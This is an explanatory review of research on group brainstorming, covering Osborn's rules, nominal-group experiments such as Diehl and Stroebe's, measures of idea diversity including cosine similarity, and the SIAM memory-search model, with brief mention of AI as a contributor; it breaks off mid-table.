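# Group Brainstorming: How Other People's Ideas Narrow or Widen Later Ones, and What Changes When AI Contributes

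## Group brainstorming and how its output is measured

In group brainstorming, several people work on one question together, offering whatever ideas come to mind and leaving criticism for later. Alex Osborn, an American advertising executive, first ran such meetings at his company in 1938. Byron (2012), in *Creative reflections on brainstorming*, quotes Osborn as saying that early participants called them "brainstorm sessions" because they were using the brain to storm a problem. Companies, schools and universities took up the method, and psychologists began to test it in the 1950s. Since the early 2020s, people have also brainstormed with language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are AI systems that are trained on text and write answers. A group with both people and AI systems contributing is called a hybrid group.

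In an ordinary session, as Byron describes it, people gather in one room (Osborn suggested six to ten) with a flip chart or whiteboard. Someone states the problem, and the group's ideas are written down one at a time. A facilitator can do this, but most sessions don't have one, so a group member writes while also trying to think of ideas. Idea generation usually lasts 20 to 60 minutes, and the group picks its favourites afterwards.

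Suppose the staff of a town library meet to brainstorm ways of attracting more visitors and come up with forty suggestions. That number is weak evidence that meeting helped, because the same people might have written more ideas at their own desks. An early remark about evening concerts may also have turned the next fifteen suggestions into variations on evening events. We therefore need to ask both whether a group produces more ideas than its members would apart and whether its ideas are more varied, since it can do well on one and badly on the other.

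### Osborn's four rules

Osborn wanted participants to follow four rules while they generate ideas:

- Hold back judgment. Nobody questions or criticises an idea, however odd, until the generating is over.
- Aim for quantity. The more ideas there are, the likelier it is that some are good.
- Welcome wild ideas.
- Combine and improve. Participants should build on what others have suggested, or join two ideas into another.

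The wording of Osborn's brainstorming rules varies between editions of his books. In the 1948 version, reproduced in IO+'s *The value of a good brainstorm and how to make it work*, he postpones criticism "until the next day" and defends wild ideas by saying that "it's easier to tone down than to think up".

Byron explains the rules' emphasis on quantity by free association, in which the first suggestions tend to be familiar ones that many people would make, and stranger ones come when the flow has nearly stopped. Building on others' ideas is the only one of the four rules that strictly needs a group, since a person alone can postpone judgment, suggest wild ideas and write a long list. Osborn expected the gain from working in a group to come from this rule, and he claimed that with all four rules the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

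### The nominal group

To measure how interaction affects brainstorming, experimenters compare two groups of the same size. People in an interactive group generate ideas together and hear or read one another's contributions. People in a nominal group, a group in name only, work alone on the same question for the same length of time, and the experimenter then pools their ideas and removes the duplicates. Rietzschel and Nijstad (2020), in *Group Creativity*, call this an "equal person-hours" comparison. Comparing a group of four with one person would not isolate the effect of interaction, because four people will usually have more ideas than one whether or not they talk. The nominal group's score estimates what the same number of people would produce if interaction neither helped nor hindered them, so any gap between the two scores measures the effect of interacting.

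People in separate rooms cannot know that someone else has already suggested a café, so counting their ideas without removing duplicates would credit the nominal group with the same café several times.

In Diehl and Stroebe's (1987) *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*, participants wore clip-on microphones and brainstormed for 15 minutes, either around a table (interactive groups) or in small separate rooms (nominal groups). An assistant transcribed the tapes and put each idea on its own card. Another assistant then removed the repeated ideas without knowing which type of group had produced them.

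Here is the scoring on a small scale, with invented numbers. Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dan each write down ten ideas for the library.

| Idea | Who wrote it | Times written | Times counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later opening hours | all four | 4 | 1 |
| A café | Ana, Ben, Chloe | 3 | 1 |
| Homework help | Ana, Dan | 2 | 1 |
| Lending out tools | Ben, Chloe | 2 | 1 |
| Film evenings | Chloe, Dan | 2 | 1 |
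| 27 other ideas | one person each | 27 | 27 |
| Total | | 40 | 32 |

The nominal group has 32 different ideas, and the overlap is 8 out of 40, or 20%. Next, a judge sorts the 32 ideas into seven categories: opening hours, food and comfort, teaching, lending, events, publicity and the building. Ana's ideas fall into four of these categories, Ben's into three, Chloe's into five and Dan's into three, while the pool covers all seven. Now suppose that four other people, talking together for the same time, produce 24 different ideas in nine categories, which is fewer ideas but greater breadth. If the nominal group's longer list had also covered more categories, the result would have been harder to interpret, because longer lists tend to cover more categories.

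Deciding what counts as a duplicate takes judgment. Diehl and Stroebe had a second assistant repeat the task on four sets, and the two assistants agreed on 99.64% of all possible pairs of ideas. That figure is less impressive than it looks because most pairs are not duplicates. Only 12 of the 780 pairs formed by the forty invented ideas above are duplicates, so a judge who noticed none of them would still agree with a perfect judge on 98.5% of the pairs.

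### What interaction can do to the flow of ideas

Most explanations of a gap between interactive and nominal groups use five terms.

Production blocking is the loss of ideas that occurs because only one group member can speak at a time. Someone who has to wait may forget an idea or decide it is no longer worth saying, and listening to others may interrupt their own thinking. *Beyond productivity loss in brainstorming groups* (2010) describes how production blocking led psychologists to a cognitive model that treats having ideas as a search through memory.

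Evaluation apprehension means holding ideas back for fear of being judged. Osborn's ban on criticism addresses this fear directly, but people can still judge ideas silently.

Diehl and Stroebe distinguish two motives for free riding, or doing less work because one is in a group. A person may do less because the experimenter will see only the pooled list and can't identify each member's share, or because others will do the work and one more idea seems unlikely to make a difference to a large group.

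Fixation means getting stuck on examples or ideas already seen, so that other kinds of idea do not come to mind. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) describes it as reliance on a familiar solution path that can build up over a session, so a person's own early ideas can cause it even when they work alone.

Cognitive stimulation is the opposite effect, in which someone else's idea brings to mind ideas one would not have reached alone. The same remark could in principle narrow or widen a listener's thinking. A mention of film evenings might lead one listener to more events, such as outdoor screenings and book-to-film clubs, and lead another to think of the unused basement, then of renting it to musicians.

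### Counting and rating ideas

Fluency is the number of ideas, not counting duplicates. Flexibility is the number of categories those ideas cover. Both are fairly easy to score once the categories are set, but a judge who uses narrow categories will report more flexibility than one who uses broad ones, so flexibility scores from different studies are hard to compare.

Originality is how rare or novel an idea is, and researchers measure it in two ways. One is to count how often an idea appears among all the answers collected, so the result depends on that set of answers. If two of forty answers mention film evenings and four mention later opening hours, film evenings are the more original idea. The other is to ask judges who do not know where the ideas came from to rate them, sometimes with novelty and surprise combined in one score. These ratings depend on what the judges know. *Brainstorming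 with a Generative Language Model* (2025) notes that language models have recently begun to rate ideas as well.

An original idea can be useless, so researchers also rate feasibility or value. These ratings are hard to combine into one score for a group. Their sum, called total quality, rises with nearly every extra idea, so it mostly tracks the number of ideas. If researchers use the average instead, a group that produces all of another group's ideas plus ten mediocre ones gets a lower score.

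Many studies therefore report the number of good ideas, meaning those above a fixed threshold. Diehl and Stroebe rated originality and feasibility on five-point scales where 1 was best. They counted an idea as good if it scored 1 on one scale and 1 or 2 on the other. Their second rater came within one point of the first on about 94% to 95% of ideas, which is a lenient test of agreement on a five-point scale.

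For some purposes only the top idea counts. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* that this is true of new products, where a company develops the best idea and discards the rest. A bad idea wastes little more than the time spent coming up with it. The expected quality of the best idea rises with the number of ideas, their average quality, and their variance. If two lists both average 5 out of 10, but one has scores from 4 to 6 and the other from 1 to 9, the second contains the best idea, and its lower scores hardly matter. To measure quality, Terwiesch and colleagues asked potential customers how likely they were to buy each product, on a five-point scale from "definitely would not purchase" to "definitely would purchase", converted the answers to numbers between 0 and 1, and averaged about 20 answers per idea.

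Researchers comparing two conditions on any of these measures often report an effect size such as Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). A d of 0.5 means the averages are half a standard deviation apart.

### Pool diversity and cosine similarity

Pool diversity is how much the ideas in a set differ from one another. Flexibility measures part of this, but sorting thousands of ideas by hand is slow, and two ideas in the same category can be nearly identical or quite different. Many recent studies therefore calculate diversity from the text of the ideas.

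The calculation starts with an embedding model, a program that converts a piece of text into a long list of numbers, or vector. Terwiesch and colleagues used lists of 512 numbers. One can picture each vector as an arrow in a space with 512 dimensions. Training arranges the arrows so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two arrows $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$:

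$$\cos(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = \frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}{\|\mathbf{a}\|\,\|\mathbf{b}\|}$$

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom line divides by the arrows' lengths, so only direction matters. Cosine distance is 1 minus this similarity. According to *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), identical texts have distance 0 and arrows at right angles have distance 1. Larger distances are possible but, according to Terwiesch and colleagues, rare in practice.

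The usual diversity score is the average distance over all pairs. For $N$ ideas whose vectors $\mathbf{z}_i$ all have length 1, *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) gives it as

$$D = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left(1 - \mathbf{z}_i\cdot\mathbf{z}_j\right)$$

Terwiesch and colleagues illustrate similarity with three student products: an adjustable book holder, an adjustable laptop riser, and a strap that fastens a water bottle to a backpack. The holder and the riser are similar because both are stands that make reading more comfortable, while the strap is very different from both. With invented similarities of 0.8 between the two stands and 0.1 between the strap and each stand, the distances are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, and their average, $D$, is about 0.67. Replacing the strap with a third adjustable stand that has a similarity of 0.8 to each of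 the others would lower $D$ to 0.2.

That last step doesn't show whether the stands are novel. Each might be a clever product that no shop sells, and judges who saw them one at a time could rate all three as highly original. Judges assess an idea's novelty by comparing it with what already exists, whereas diversity depends on how much the ideas in a set differ from each other. A hundred people could therefore each hand in an idea that seems novel by itself, even though the hundred ideas are all variations on one theme.

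*Scanvas* (2026) points out that because $D$ is an average, the number of ideas does not directly determine it, so a short list and a long one are comparable. But $D$ can fail to reveal duplicates. A pool of twenty copies of one idea and twenty copies of another, at distance 1, contains only two ideas, yet its $D$ is 0.51 because 400 of the 780 pairs contain both ideas. Other measures reveal the duplication. The average distance from each idea to its nearest neighbour is 0 in this pool, and the Vendi Score, which estimates how many effectively different items a set contains, is 2. Terwiesch and colleagues also use the average link length in a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that joins all the ideas; here 38 of the 39 links have length zero.

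Deng and colleagues distinguish two sources of diversity. Diversity between contributors is high when people start from different kinds of ideas, and diversity within a contributor is high when one person's ideas range widely. Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dan could each stick to a single theme and still produce a varied pool if their themes differ.

Embedding similarity reflects wording as well as meaning. In an example from Deng and colleagues, two people used different words to suggest eating fruit every day, and the similarity between their ideas was only 0.37. A language model's proposals for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app. Because people phrase things in their own ways and a model tends to repeat its phrasing, the measure can exaggerate how much more varied human ideas are. To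 check for this, Terwiesch and colleagues have a language model rewrite all the ideas and then measure similarity again.

Yang, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *StructSim*, describe a related weakness of embeddings, which can miss how an idea works. Two of their ideas for washing clothes with less water use pressurised carbon dioxide and near-critical water. Experts see both as cleaning with a pressurised fluid, but an embedding may rate them as different because the substances differ. It may also rate two ideas as similar because both involve microbubbles, even though one uses the bubbles to float dirt away and the other makes them vibrate to shake it loose. Yang and colleagues have a language model break each idea into its purpose, mechanism and concrete implementation, then compare these parts, giving the core mechanism the most weight. Their similarity scores matched the judgments of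 12 experts 31% better than embeddings did. Deng and colleagues instead sort each idea into categories along three dimensions without using embeddings, which is closer to the older practice of measuring diversity by counting categories.

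## 1957 to 1987: why groups produced fewer ideas than people working alone

In the 1957 edition of *Applied Imagination*, Osborn repeated his claim that the average person thinks up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. This claim is precise enough to test. If he was right, an interactive group of four should produce about twice as many ideas as a nominal group of four.

Three psychologists at Yale University, Taylor, Berry and Block, published the first test in 1958. They gave three problems, at 12 minutes each, to twelve groups of four and to 48 people working alone. Sosa (2020), in *Retrospective and Prospective of the Study of Design Creativity*, points out that in the paper's first comparison, a group of four produced far more ideas than one person on every problem. Taylor and his colleagues then sorted the 48 solitary workers into twelve nominal groups of four, a method Taylor had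 already used in research on problem solving. The nominal groups produced nearly twice as many different ideas as the interactive groups, whereas Osborn had claimed a two-to-one advantage for groups that met.

The nominal groups' advantage was that they produced more ideas. According to Osten's 1992 master's thesis at Purdue University, *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking*, the two kinds of group did not differ on the Yale study's other measures, such as feasibility and effectiveness, once the number of ideas was accounted for. A March 1958 Science News headline, *“Brainstorming” No Aid to Creative Thinking*, omitted this distinction.

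Many researchers repeated the comparison, and not only with students. Dunnette, Campbell and Jaastad (1963), in *The effect of group participation on brainstorming effectiveness for 2 industrial samples*, recruited 48 research scientists and 48 advertising staff at the Minnesota Mining and Manufacturing Company, now 3M. Each person brainstormed some problems alone and equivalent problems in a group of four. The nominal groups, formed by pooling the ideas of people who had worked alone, again produced more ideas, even though half of the participants worked in advertising, Osborn's own field.

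In 1987 Diehl and Stroebe, psychologists at the University of Tübingen in West Germany, listed 22 such experiments. Nominal groups produced more ideas in 18 of them, and there was no difference in the other four. Those four all used pairs, in which each person has only one other to wait for, but a fifth experiment with pairs, from 1982, favoured the nominal groups.

The results on quality are less clear. Nominal groups scored higher in all six studies that added up quality ratings, as expected, since the total rises with the number of ideas. Results for average quality, and for the number of good or original ideas, varied between studies and sometimes between topics within a study.

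In 1991 Mullen, Johnson and Salas pooled the results of 20 studies in a meta-analysis and also found that interactive groups did worse. Byron quotes them as calling the long popularity of brainstorming "unequivocally and substantively misguided".

Sosa thinks this research tested something other than brainstorming. Osborn wanted participants to receive a one-page brief at least two days ahead and a leader to restart a flagging session with prepared ideas and questions. The early experimenters provided neither. They also tended to set toy problems, such as what would happen if everyone had an extra thumb on each hand. Osborn also meant group sessions to supplement solitary work, in a "triple attack" where people think alone, then together, then alone again.

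These points limit what we can conclude from the experiments about a well-run session with a trained leader. They matter less for ordinary sessions, most of which have no facilitator. Byron notes that in experiments from 1959, groups given Osborn's rules produced more and better ideas than groups given none, so the rules may be good advice even if meeting as a group is not.

Sosa's other complaint is that four people working alone for 12 minutes have 48 minutes in total to voice ideas, while a group of four has to share 12. This is true, but people in a spoken meeting always have to share the time, so the complaint comes close to explaining why groups produce fewer ideas. Diehl and Stroebe examined whether that explanation is right.

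### Three explanations and their predictions

Psychologists had proposed production blocking, evaluation apprehension and free riding as causes. Each explanation makes a prediction that can fail.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is the main cause |
|---|---|
| Production blocking | People working alone will also lose ideas if they have to wait for a turn to speak. |
| Evaluation apprehension | Adding an outside judge will cost solitary workers many ideas and group members few, because group members are already holding back. |
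| Free riding | The gap will close when people in both settings expect the same kind of assessment, whether of each person's ideas or of the pooled list. |

Most of the evidence available before 1987 fitted more than one explanation, so it didn't settle why interactive groups produced fewer ideas. In 1970 Bouchard and Hare compared groups of five, seven and nine people, and found that interactive groups fell further behind nominal ones at larger sizes. Blocking could explain this, because people wait longer to speak in a larger group. Free riding could also explain it, because both motives for it are stronger in a larger group.

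The evidence that fear of judgment, or evaluation apprehension, reduced output is mixed. In 1969, Collaros and Anderson told members of some groups that everyone else in their group had brainstorming experience, members of other groups that one unnamed person did, and the rest nothing. People who thought everyone else was experienced produced the fewest ideas and reported the most reluctance to speak. Fear of judgment could explain this, but Diehl and Stroebe point out that people who think everyone else is better qualified may also decide that nobody needs their ideas. In 1980, Maginn and Harris found evidence against the role of fear. They told people working alone that three judges were listening behind a one-way mirror, and output did not drop significantly.

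Some direct evidence supported the free-riding explanation. Harkins and Petty (1982) had people write uses for an object on cards and drop them into a common box, so nobody could tell who had written what. Participants produced more uses when they believed that each person had a different object and that nobody else could therefore do their share. But Harkins and Petty did not compare interactive with nominal groups, so the experiment could not show how much of the gap free riding explained.

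### Testing free riding and fear of judgment

Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment tested free riding. They paid 48 boys aged 15 to 17 from a Tübingen high school to suggest ways of improving relations between Germans and foreign "guest workers". Half worked in groups of four and half worked alone. Within each half, some expected the experimenter to compare their individual output with that of someone in the other setting, and others expected only pooled output to be compared. People working alone normally expect to be assessed individually and group members expect to be assessed collectively, so this design separated the effect of the expected assessment from the effect of working in a group.

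| Average per four people | Individual assessment | Collective assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas, interactive groups | 32.33 | 23.66 |
| Ideas, nominal groups | 84.33 | 64.66 |
| Good ideas, interactive groups | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Good ideas, nominal groups | 13.33 | 5.66 |

People who expected individual assessment produced about a third more ideas, whether they worked alone or together, which suggests that free riding is real. But individual assessment did not close the gap between nominal and interactive groups. Even nominal groups whose members expected only collective assessment produced twice as many ideas as interactive groups whose members expected individual assessment. Working alone or together accounted for 83% of the variation in the number of ideas, and the assessment instructions accounted for 8%. Diehl and Stroebe suggest that people have little reason to free ride when suggesting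 an idea takes almost no effort and they have to stay for the full 15 minutes anyway. Free riding is much stronger in tasks like rope pulling, where doing less saves physical effort.

Their second experiment tested whether fear of judgment can reduce the number of ideas at all, since Maginn and Harris had found no effect. Thirty-six male psychology students each brainstormed alone on two of four topics. A third of them learned that judges behind a one-way mirror would rate their ideas. Another third learned that a video of them would be shown in psychology classes. The rest faced neither threat. Averaged over the four topics, students who faced neither threat had about 47 ideas per topic, and students under either threat had about 26.

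The threat of judgment mattered just as much for harmless topics, such as improving television entertainment, as for controversial ones, where a student might voice an opinion that other students disliked. Diehl and Stroebe had expected it to matter only for the controversial topics. Fear of judgment can cut a person's output nearly in half. But all of these students were working alone, so the finding doesn't show whether members of a brainstorming group, who are told not to criticise, make each other nearly as afraid.

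In their third experiment, Diehl and Stroebe tested whether members of ordinary groups are already afraid of being judged. If they are, an additional threat from outside should change little for them and a great deal for people working alone. The researchers combined the judges with the camera, returned to the guest-worker topic and assigned 64 students to eight conditions. Among people who expected to be assessed individually, the threat cut the output of nominal groups from 102 ideas to 66, and of interactive groups from 52.5 to 40. Among people who expected to be assessed collectively, it made almost no difference in either setting, presumably because assessing the whole group does not expose anyone in particular.

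The fall from 102 to 66 is steeper than the fall from 52.5 to 40, as the fear explanation predicts, but the difference was far from statistically significant. With 16 groups across eight conditions, each average comes from only two groups, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. Diehl and Stroebe also concede that the prediction depends on fear having a ceiling that groups have already reached. And when fewer than four people turned up for a group session, the experimenters had them work alone, so assignment was not fully random. Despite these doubts, the gap between nominal and interactive groups was large. Nominal groups did better in every pairing of conditions, and whether people worked alone or together again explained more than 70% of the variation.

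### Making people wait: the fourth experiment

Diehl and Stroebe tested the effect of blocking by imposing it on people who were sitting alone. They couldn't remove it from a spoken group discussion, because people who all talk at once can't hear each other. If waiting for a turn holds groups back, people working alone who have to wait should produce as few ideas as a group.

Sixty psychology students took part in same-sex sets of four, with three sets in each of five treatments. In three of the treatments, each student sat in a separate room with a microphone and a panel of four lights, a green one for that student and a red one for each of the other three in the set. When someone spoke, a sensor switched on that person's light in all four rooms, and the light went off after 1.5 seconds of silence.

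The three treatments with lights differed in when students could speak and whether they could hear one another. In the first, students could speak only when no other light was on, and they heard one another through earphones, as in a group discussion without the shared room. In the second, they followed the same rule without earphones, so they waited for people they could not hear. In the third, they again had no earphones, and they could ignore the lights and speak whenever they liked. The other two conditions were an ordinary interactive group around a table and students working alone.

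Everyone practiced on another topic for eight minutes, then had 15 minutes to suggest ways of reducing unemployment in Germany. The averages below count the different ideas produced by each set of four people.

| Treatment | Had to wait to speak | Heard the others | Ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive group, one room | Yes | Yes | 55.67 |
| Separate rooms, lights and earphones | Yes | Yes | 37.67 |
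| Separate rooms, lights, no earphones | Yes | No | 45.67 |
| Separate rooms, lights, free to speak | No | No | 102.67 |
| Alone, ordinary conditions | No | No | 106.00 |

Sets of people who had to wait averaged between 38 and 56 ideas, depending on the treatment, and sets who did not have to wait averaged more than 100. Whether people had to wait accounted for 96% of the variation between the five treatments. Differences among the treatments with waiting were not statistically significant, and neither were differences among those without it.

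The two treatments in which people waited in separate rooms are the most informative, because comparing them suggests that listening caused little of the loss from blocking. Students who waited and listened produced 65 fewer ideas than those who spoke freely, and taking away the earphones restored only eight of them. It should have restored most of them if the main problem was that other people's remarks are distracting or make an idea seem not worth adding.

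Fear of what the group would think also does not explain the drop in ideas. Students without earphones knew that the other three could not hear them, yet they still produced fewer than half as many ideas as students who were free to speak. The tape recorder and the experimenter were present in every treatment, so fear of them cannot explain the difference. The lights themselves did not reduce output, since students who could ignore them did about as well as students who worked alone in the ordinary way.

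### How far the argument holds

The whole experiment had only 15 sets of people, so its conclusions are more secure where the differences are large. The gap between waiting and not waiting is so wide that chance is a very unlikely explanation. The conclusion that listening makes no difference is much less secure, because three sets per treatment cannot reliably detect a difference of eight ideas, or even of 18, which is how far the students with earphones fell below the ordinary interactive groups. Listening may have reduced the number of ideas, or increased it a little, without the difference being detectable in these data.

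Another difficulty is that Diehl and Stroebe told the students who had to wait that they were in a group condition, and those who were free to speak that they were in an individual condition. The two sets of students therefore differed in what they believed about their situation as well as in whether they had to wait, and someone who thinks of a task as a group's job may try less hard.

The experiment did not rule out free riding. Every student expected to be assessed individually, so that differences in assessment would not affect the comparison. The experiment therefore could not show how much free riding adds to the loss in a normal meeting, where nobody counts each person's ideas, though the first experiment suggests that it adds something. The students in these groups were also peers, and the halved output in the second experiment suggests that fear could matter more in a meeting where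 people expect to be judged, for example by a manager. Byron adds that the causes can reinforce each other, because a long wait gives someone time to lose confidence in an idea, and a person who repeatedly stays silent for this reason will look like a free rider.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the quality of the ideas. Independent ratings exist only for the first experiment, in which average originality and feasibility did not differ significantly between settings. Because the number of good ideas correlated strongly with the total number of ideas (0.82), Diehl and Stroebe decided further ratings were not worth the effort and only counted ideas in later experiments. If waiting makes people drop their weaker ideas, those counts would exaggerate the harm of waiting. The first experiment showed no sign of this, since its interactive groups produced fewer good ideas as well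 as fewer ideas overall, but it had only 12 sets of people.

Later work partly supports the emphasis on waiting. Osten ran 171 psychology students in groups of three, varying how much blocking they faced and whether outsiders would evaluate them. Groups with less blocking produced significantly more ideas, and evaluation made no significant difference.

In their meta-analysis, Mullen, Johnson and Salas reached a different conclusion. They found that groups fell further behind people working alone when the groups were larger, when an experimenter was present, and when members spoke their ideas aloud instead of writing them. They thought this pattern strongly supported social causes, meaning the arousal and self-consciousness that come with being among other people. They thought turn-taking explained it poorly and free riding explained it worst.

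Blocking would produce two of their three findings, however, since larger groups wait longer and people who write don't have to wait at all. In all of the pooled studies, the interactive groups had to take turns and the nominal groups did not. Comparing these studies can therefore show what makes the loss bigger or smaller, but not how much of it would remain if nobody had to wait. Diehl and Stroebe's fourth experiment varied waiting directly, so it is the better evidence on this point despite its small size.

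### Why should waiting cost ideas?

Groups seemed to have enough time, so it was unclear why waiting reduced their output. In the fourth experiment, interactive groups talked for only 73% of their 15-minute session, leaving about four minutes of silence. Students who had to wait, like the others, rated the time available as sufficient. In the first experiment, groups had voiced more than 90% of their ideas by the 10th to 12th minute. The Yale researchers had chosen 12-minute sessions after trial runs because that was long enough for group members to say everything that occurred to them, and they noticed long silences towards the end.

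A simple shortage of speaking time would therefore not explain the loss. Diehl and Stroebe also rejected giving a group of four a full hour as a remedy, because its members could think while others talked, which would give them an unfair advantage over people working alone. To justify the extra time, they would also need to be more than four times as productive as people working alone.

They offered two other explanations. The first is that people can keep only a few ideas in mind at once, so someone who is holding on to an idea until the speaker finishes may be unable to develop another. Extra time at the end of a session doesn't help someone who lost a train of thought early on. If this explanation is right, letting group members write their ideas down should help. A 1974 experiment by Street offers some support, since groups of three produced more ideas when each member wrote down their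 own than when they dictated them to a recorder.

The other explanation, which Diehl and Stroebe favoured, is about motivation. A person alone with a microphone for 15 minutes feels obliged to fill the time and solely responsible for any silence. A group member can relax while others talk and shares the embarrassment when everyone falls quiet. This explanation fits the results for the students without earphones, who believed they were in a group and could see from the lights that others were speaking. It fits the third experiment less well, because a sizable minority of people working alone complained of having too much time and some group members complained of having too little. People who are glad to let others fill the session should not want a longer one. Diehl and Stroebe's design could not separate the two explanations. In 1991, experimenters began to control the length and timing of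 the delays.

### Why people still believe in groups

These findings did little to harm the reputation of group sessions. In *The Group Performance Illusion*, Jourden and Heath (1993) asked 101 business students to compare the imagined output of an interactive group of five with the pooled ideas of five people who had worked alone. Before brainstorming, 65% expected the group to have more ideas and 54% expected it to have better ones. The students then spent 20 minutes alone, in pairs or in fours, listing new products that 3M could sell to college students, before working on logic problems. Afterwards, 78% favoured the group on quantity and 66% on quality. Since some of the 101 had worked alone, these figures don't show how much of the increase came from being in a group.

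Employees with considerable training in teamwork also misjudged how well they brainstormed in groups. In *Performance and Perceptions of Brainstormers in an Organizational Setting* (1995), they brainstormed about an issue from their own jobs, both alone and in groups of four. The groups produced about half as many ideas as nominal groups, which pool the ideas of the same number of people working alone. Yet the employees rated their own performance more favourably after working in a group and believed they brainstormed better that way.

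Groups overrate their work partly because they never see the list their members would have written apart. But people overrate their groups even when they can compare. In another of Jourden and Heath's experiments, students had half an hour to build the tallest tower from newspaper and masking tape, in full view of the other builders. Groups of three guessed, on average, that they had beaten 59% of the other groups, while individuals guessed that they had beaten 42% of the other individuals. Accurate guesses would have averaged about 50%. Students in the brainstorming experiment also found working in a group more fun and less stressful, and a week later their opinions of their own performance had hardly changed.

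*Why do we still believe in group brainstorming?* (Jarrett, 2006) describes a further explanation from Bernard Nijstad and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam. They propose that people in groups notice fewer of their own failures to think of something. Someone working alone will almost certainly notice when they run out of ideas. In a meeting, another person is often talking at that moment, so people mistake having no ideas for listening.

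## 1991 to 2006: how waiting and listening affect the search for ideas

Diehl and Stroebe's 1987 experiment with signal lights showed that having to wait for a turn can halve the number of ideas people produce, even when the session leaves time to spare, but it did not show why. Their 1991 follow-up showed that groups lose ideas mainly because members cannot make good use of the time they spend waiting, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, a free textbook series.

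Counting ideas can show that groups lose some of them, but explaining why time spent waiting is wasted requires a theory of how people come up with ideas. Over the next fifteen years, Stroebe worked on such a theory with Bernard Nijstad and another psychologist, Lodewijkx. They treated coming up with ideas as a search through memory and asked which parts of the search suffer when people have to wait and which benefit when they hear others' ideas.

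### What long and unpredictable waits disrupt

In a real meeting, it is hard to separate the length of a wait from other factors, such as who is talking and how interesting they are. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx (2003) therefore ran three experiments in which people worked individually at computers, and imposed delays between having an idea and being able to express it, to mimic waiting while someone else spoke.

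Relatively long delays disrupted the organisation of people's ideas. People who work undisturbed tend to produce ideas in runs, perhaps several about events and then several about lending. Someone who suggests film evenings, then tool lending, then author talks, then sewing machine lending covers the same two categories but keeps switching between them. Unpredictable delays instead reduced flexibility, meaning that people's ideas covered fewer categories.

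In a 2004 overview, *Why brainstorming in groups impairs creativity*, Stroebe and Nijstad explain the difference by dividing idea generation into two phases. A person first activates knowledge relevant to the problem, such as what they know about evening events, and then uses it to produce ideas. Long waits interfere with the second phase, presumably because the activated knowledge fades. Unpredictable waits interfere with the first phase, which takes more effort. Someone who may have to speak at any moment will find it hard to start a demanding search for a new line of thought and is likely to stay with the current one.

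The delay experiments are evidence against an earlier suggestion that waiting reduces the number of ideas by weakening motivation, because people in groups feel less obliged to fill the time. Participants working alone at a computer had no group to leave the work to. A loss of motivation should also have made them do worse in every respect, but one kind of delay made their ideas less organized and the other narrowed the range of their ideas. The computer delays were silent, however, whereas someone waiting in a meeting has to listen to the person who is speaking, which might make the wait more disruptive or might give them something new to think about.

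### A search driven by cues

Nijstad and Stroebe call their theory Search for Ideas in Associative Memory, or SIAM. It adapts a 1981 model of how people recall lists of words, which Raaijmakers and Shiffrin set out in *Search of Associative Memory*. In that model, people retrieve memories by means of cues. A cue can be a word, or part of the context, such as the room or the person's mood. Every cue has stronger links to some memories than to others, and the link between two words grows with the time a person spends holding both in mind. When someone has several cues in mind, the strengths of their links multiply. If all cues count equally, the chance that cues $Q_1$ to $Q_m$ will call up memory $i$ is

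$$P(i) = \frac{\prod_{j} S(Q_j, i)}{\sum_{k}\prod_{j} S(Q_j, k)}$$

where $S$ is the strength of the link between a cue and a memory, and the bottom line adds up the same product for every memory $k$.

The formula helps to explain how an idea can narrow or widen what comes next. Suppose Chloe, one of the four people in the invented library example, has three clusters of relevant knowledge: events, lending and the building. The library problem has links of strength 6, 3 and 1 to these clusters, respectively. Her own idea of film evenings has links of 8, 1 and 1, and Dan's suggestion of renting the basement to musicians has links of 1, 1 and 12.

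| Cues in Chloe's mind | Events | Lending | Building |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| The problem and her film evenings | 92% | 6% | 2% |
| The problem and Dan's basement | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| The problem, film evenings and the basement | 76% | 5% | 19% |

Chloe's first idea makes it very likely that her next one will also concern events, so fixation can occur without a group. After Dan's remark, she is most likely to look for ideas about the building. But the remark has much less effect if she is still thinking about film evenings when he speaks.

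In *How the group affects the mind* (2006), Nijstad and Stroebe describe idea generation as a repeated search of this kind. Written as a procedure, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Form a cue from the problem and whatever else is in mind, and use it to activate a cluster of knowledge.
2. Try to produce an idea from that cluster.
3. If an idea comes, add it to the cue and try again, which usually keeps the search in the same cluster.
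4. If attempts keep failing, drop the cluster and go back to step 1 with a new cue.
5. If new cues keep failing too, stop.

Nijstad and Stroebe call an attempt that produces no idea a cognitive failure. The search works by negative feedback, in that people continue while they have fewer ideas than they want. Repeated failures lead them to change direction or give up. Failures also affect how satisfied people are and how much they enjoy the task.

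If group members notice fewer of their own failures, as Nijstad and his colleagues proposed, groups should keep going longer than people working alone. Most brainstorming experiments cannot show this because they set a fixed time limit. In *Persistence in brainstorming*, Nijstad, van Vianen and colleagues removed the limit. Students worked in interactive or nominal groups of three, and half were told to continue until they ran out of ideas, the other half until they were satisfied with their performance. The interactive groups were more persistent, as the model predicts. However, people who take turns also need longer to say the same number of ideas, so the result is not strong evidence that noticing fewer failures is the reason.

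### Chloe's search in three conditions

To see the effect of waiting and listening, suppose Chloe changes her cue after two failures in a row, and the start of her session is divided into ten equal moments. In the first condition, she works alone. In the second, she must wait for a turn to speak without knowing when it will come. In the third, people type their ideas, so she never has to wait, and Dan's suggestion appears on her screen at moment 4.

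| Moment | Alone | Waiting for a turn | Reading Dan's idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Activates events | Activates events | Activates events |
| 2 | Film evenings | Thinks of film evenings | Film evenings |
| 3 | Author talks | Waits | Author talks |
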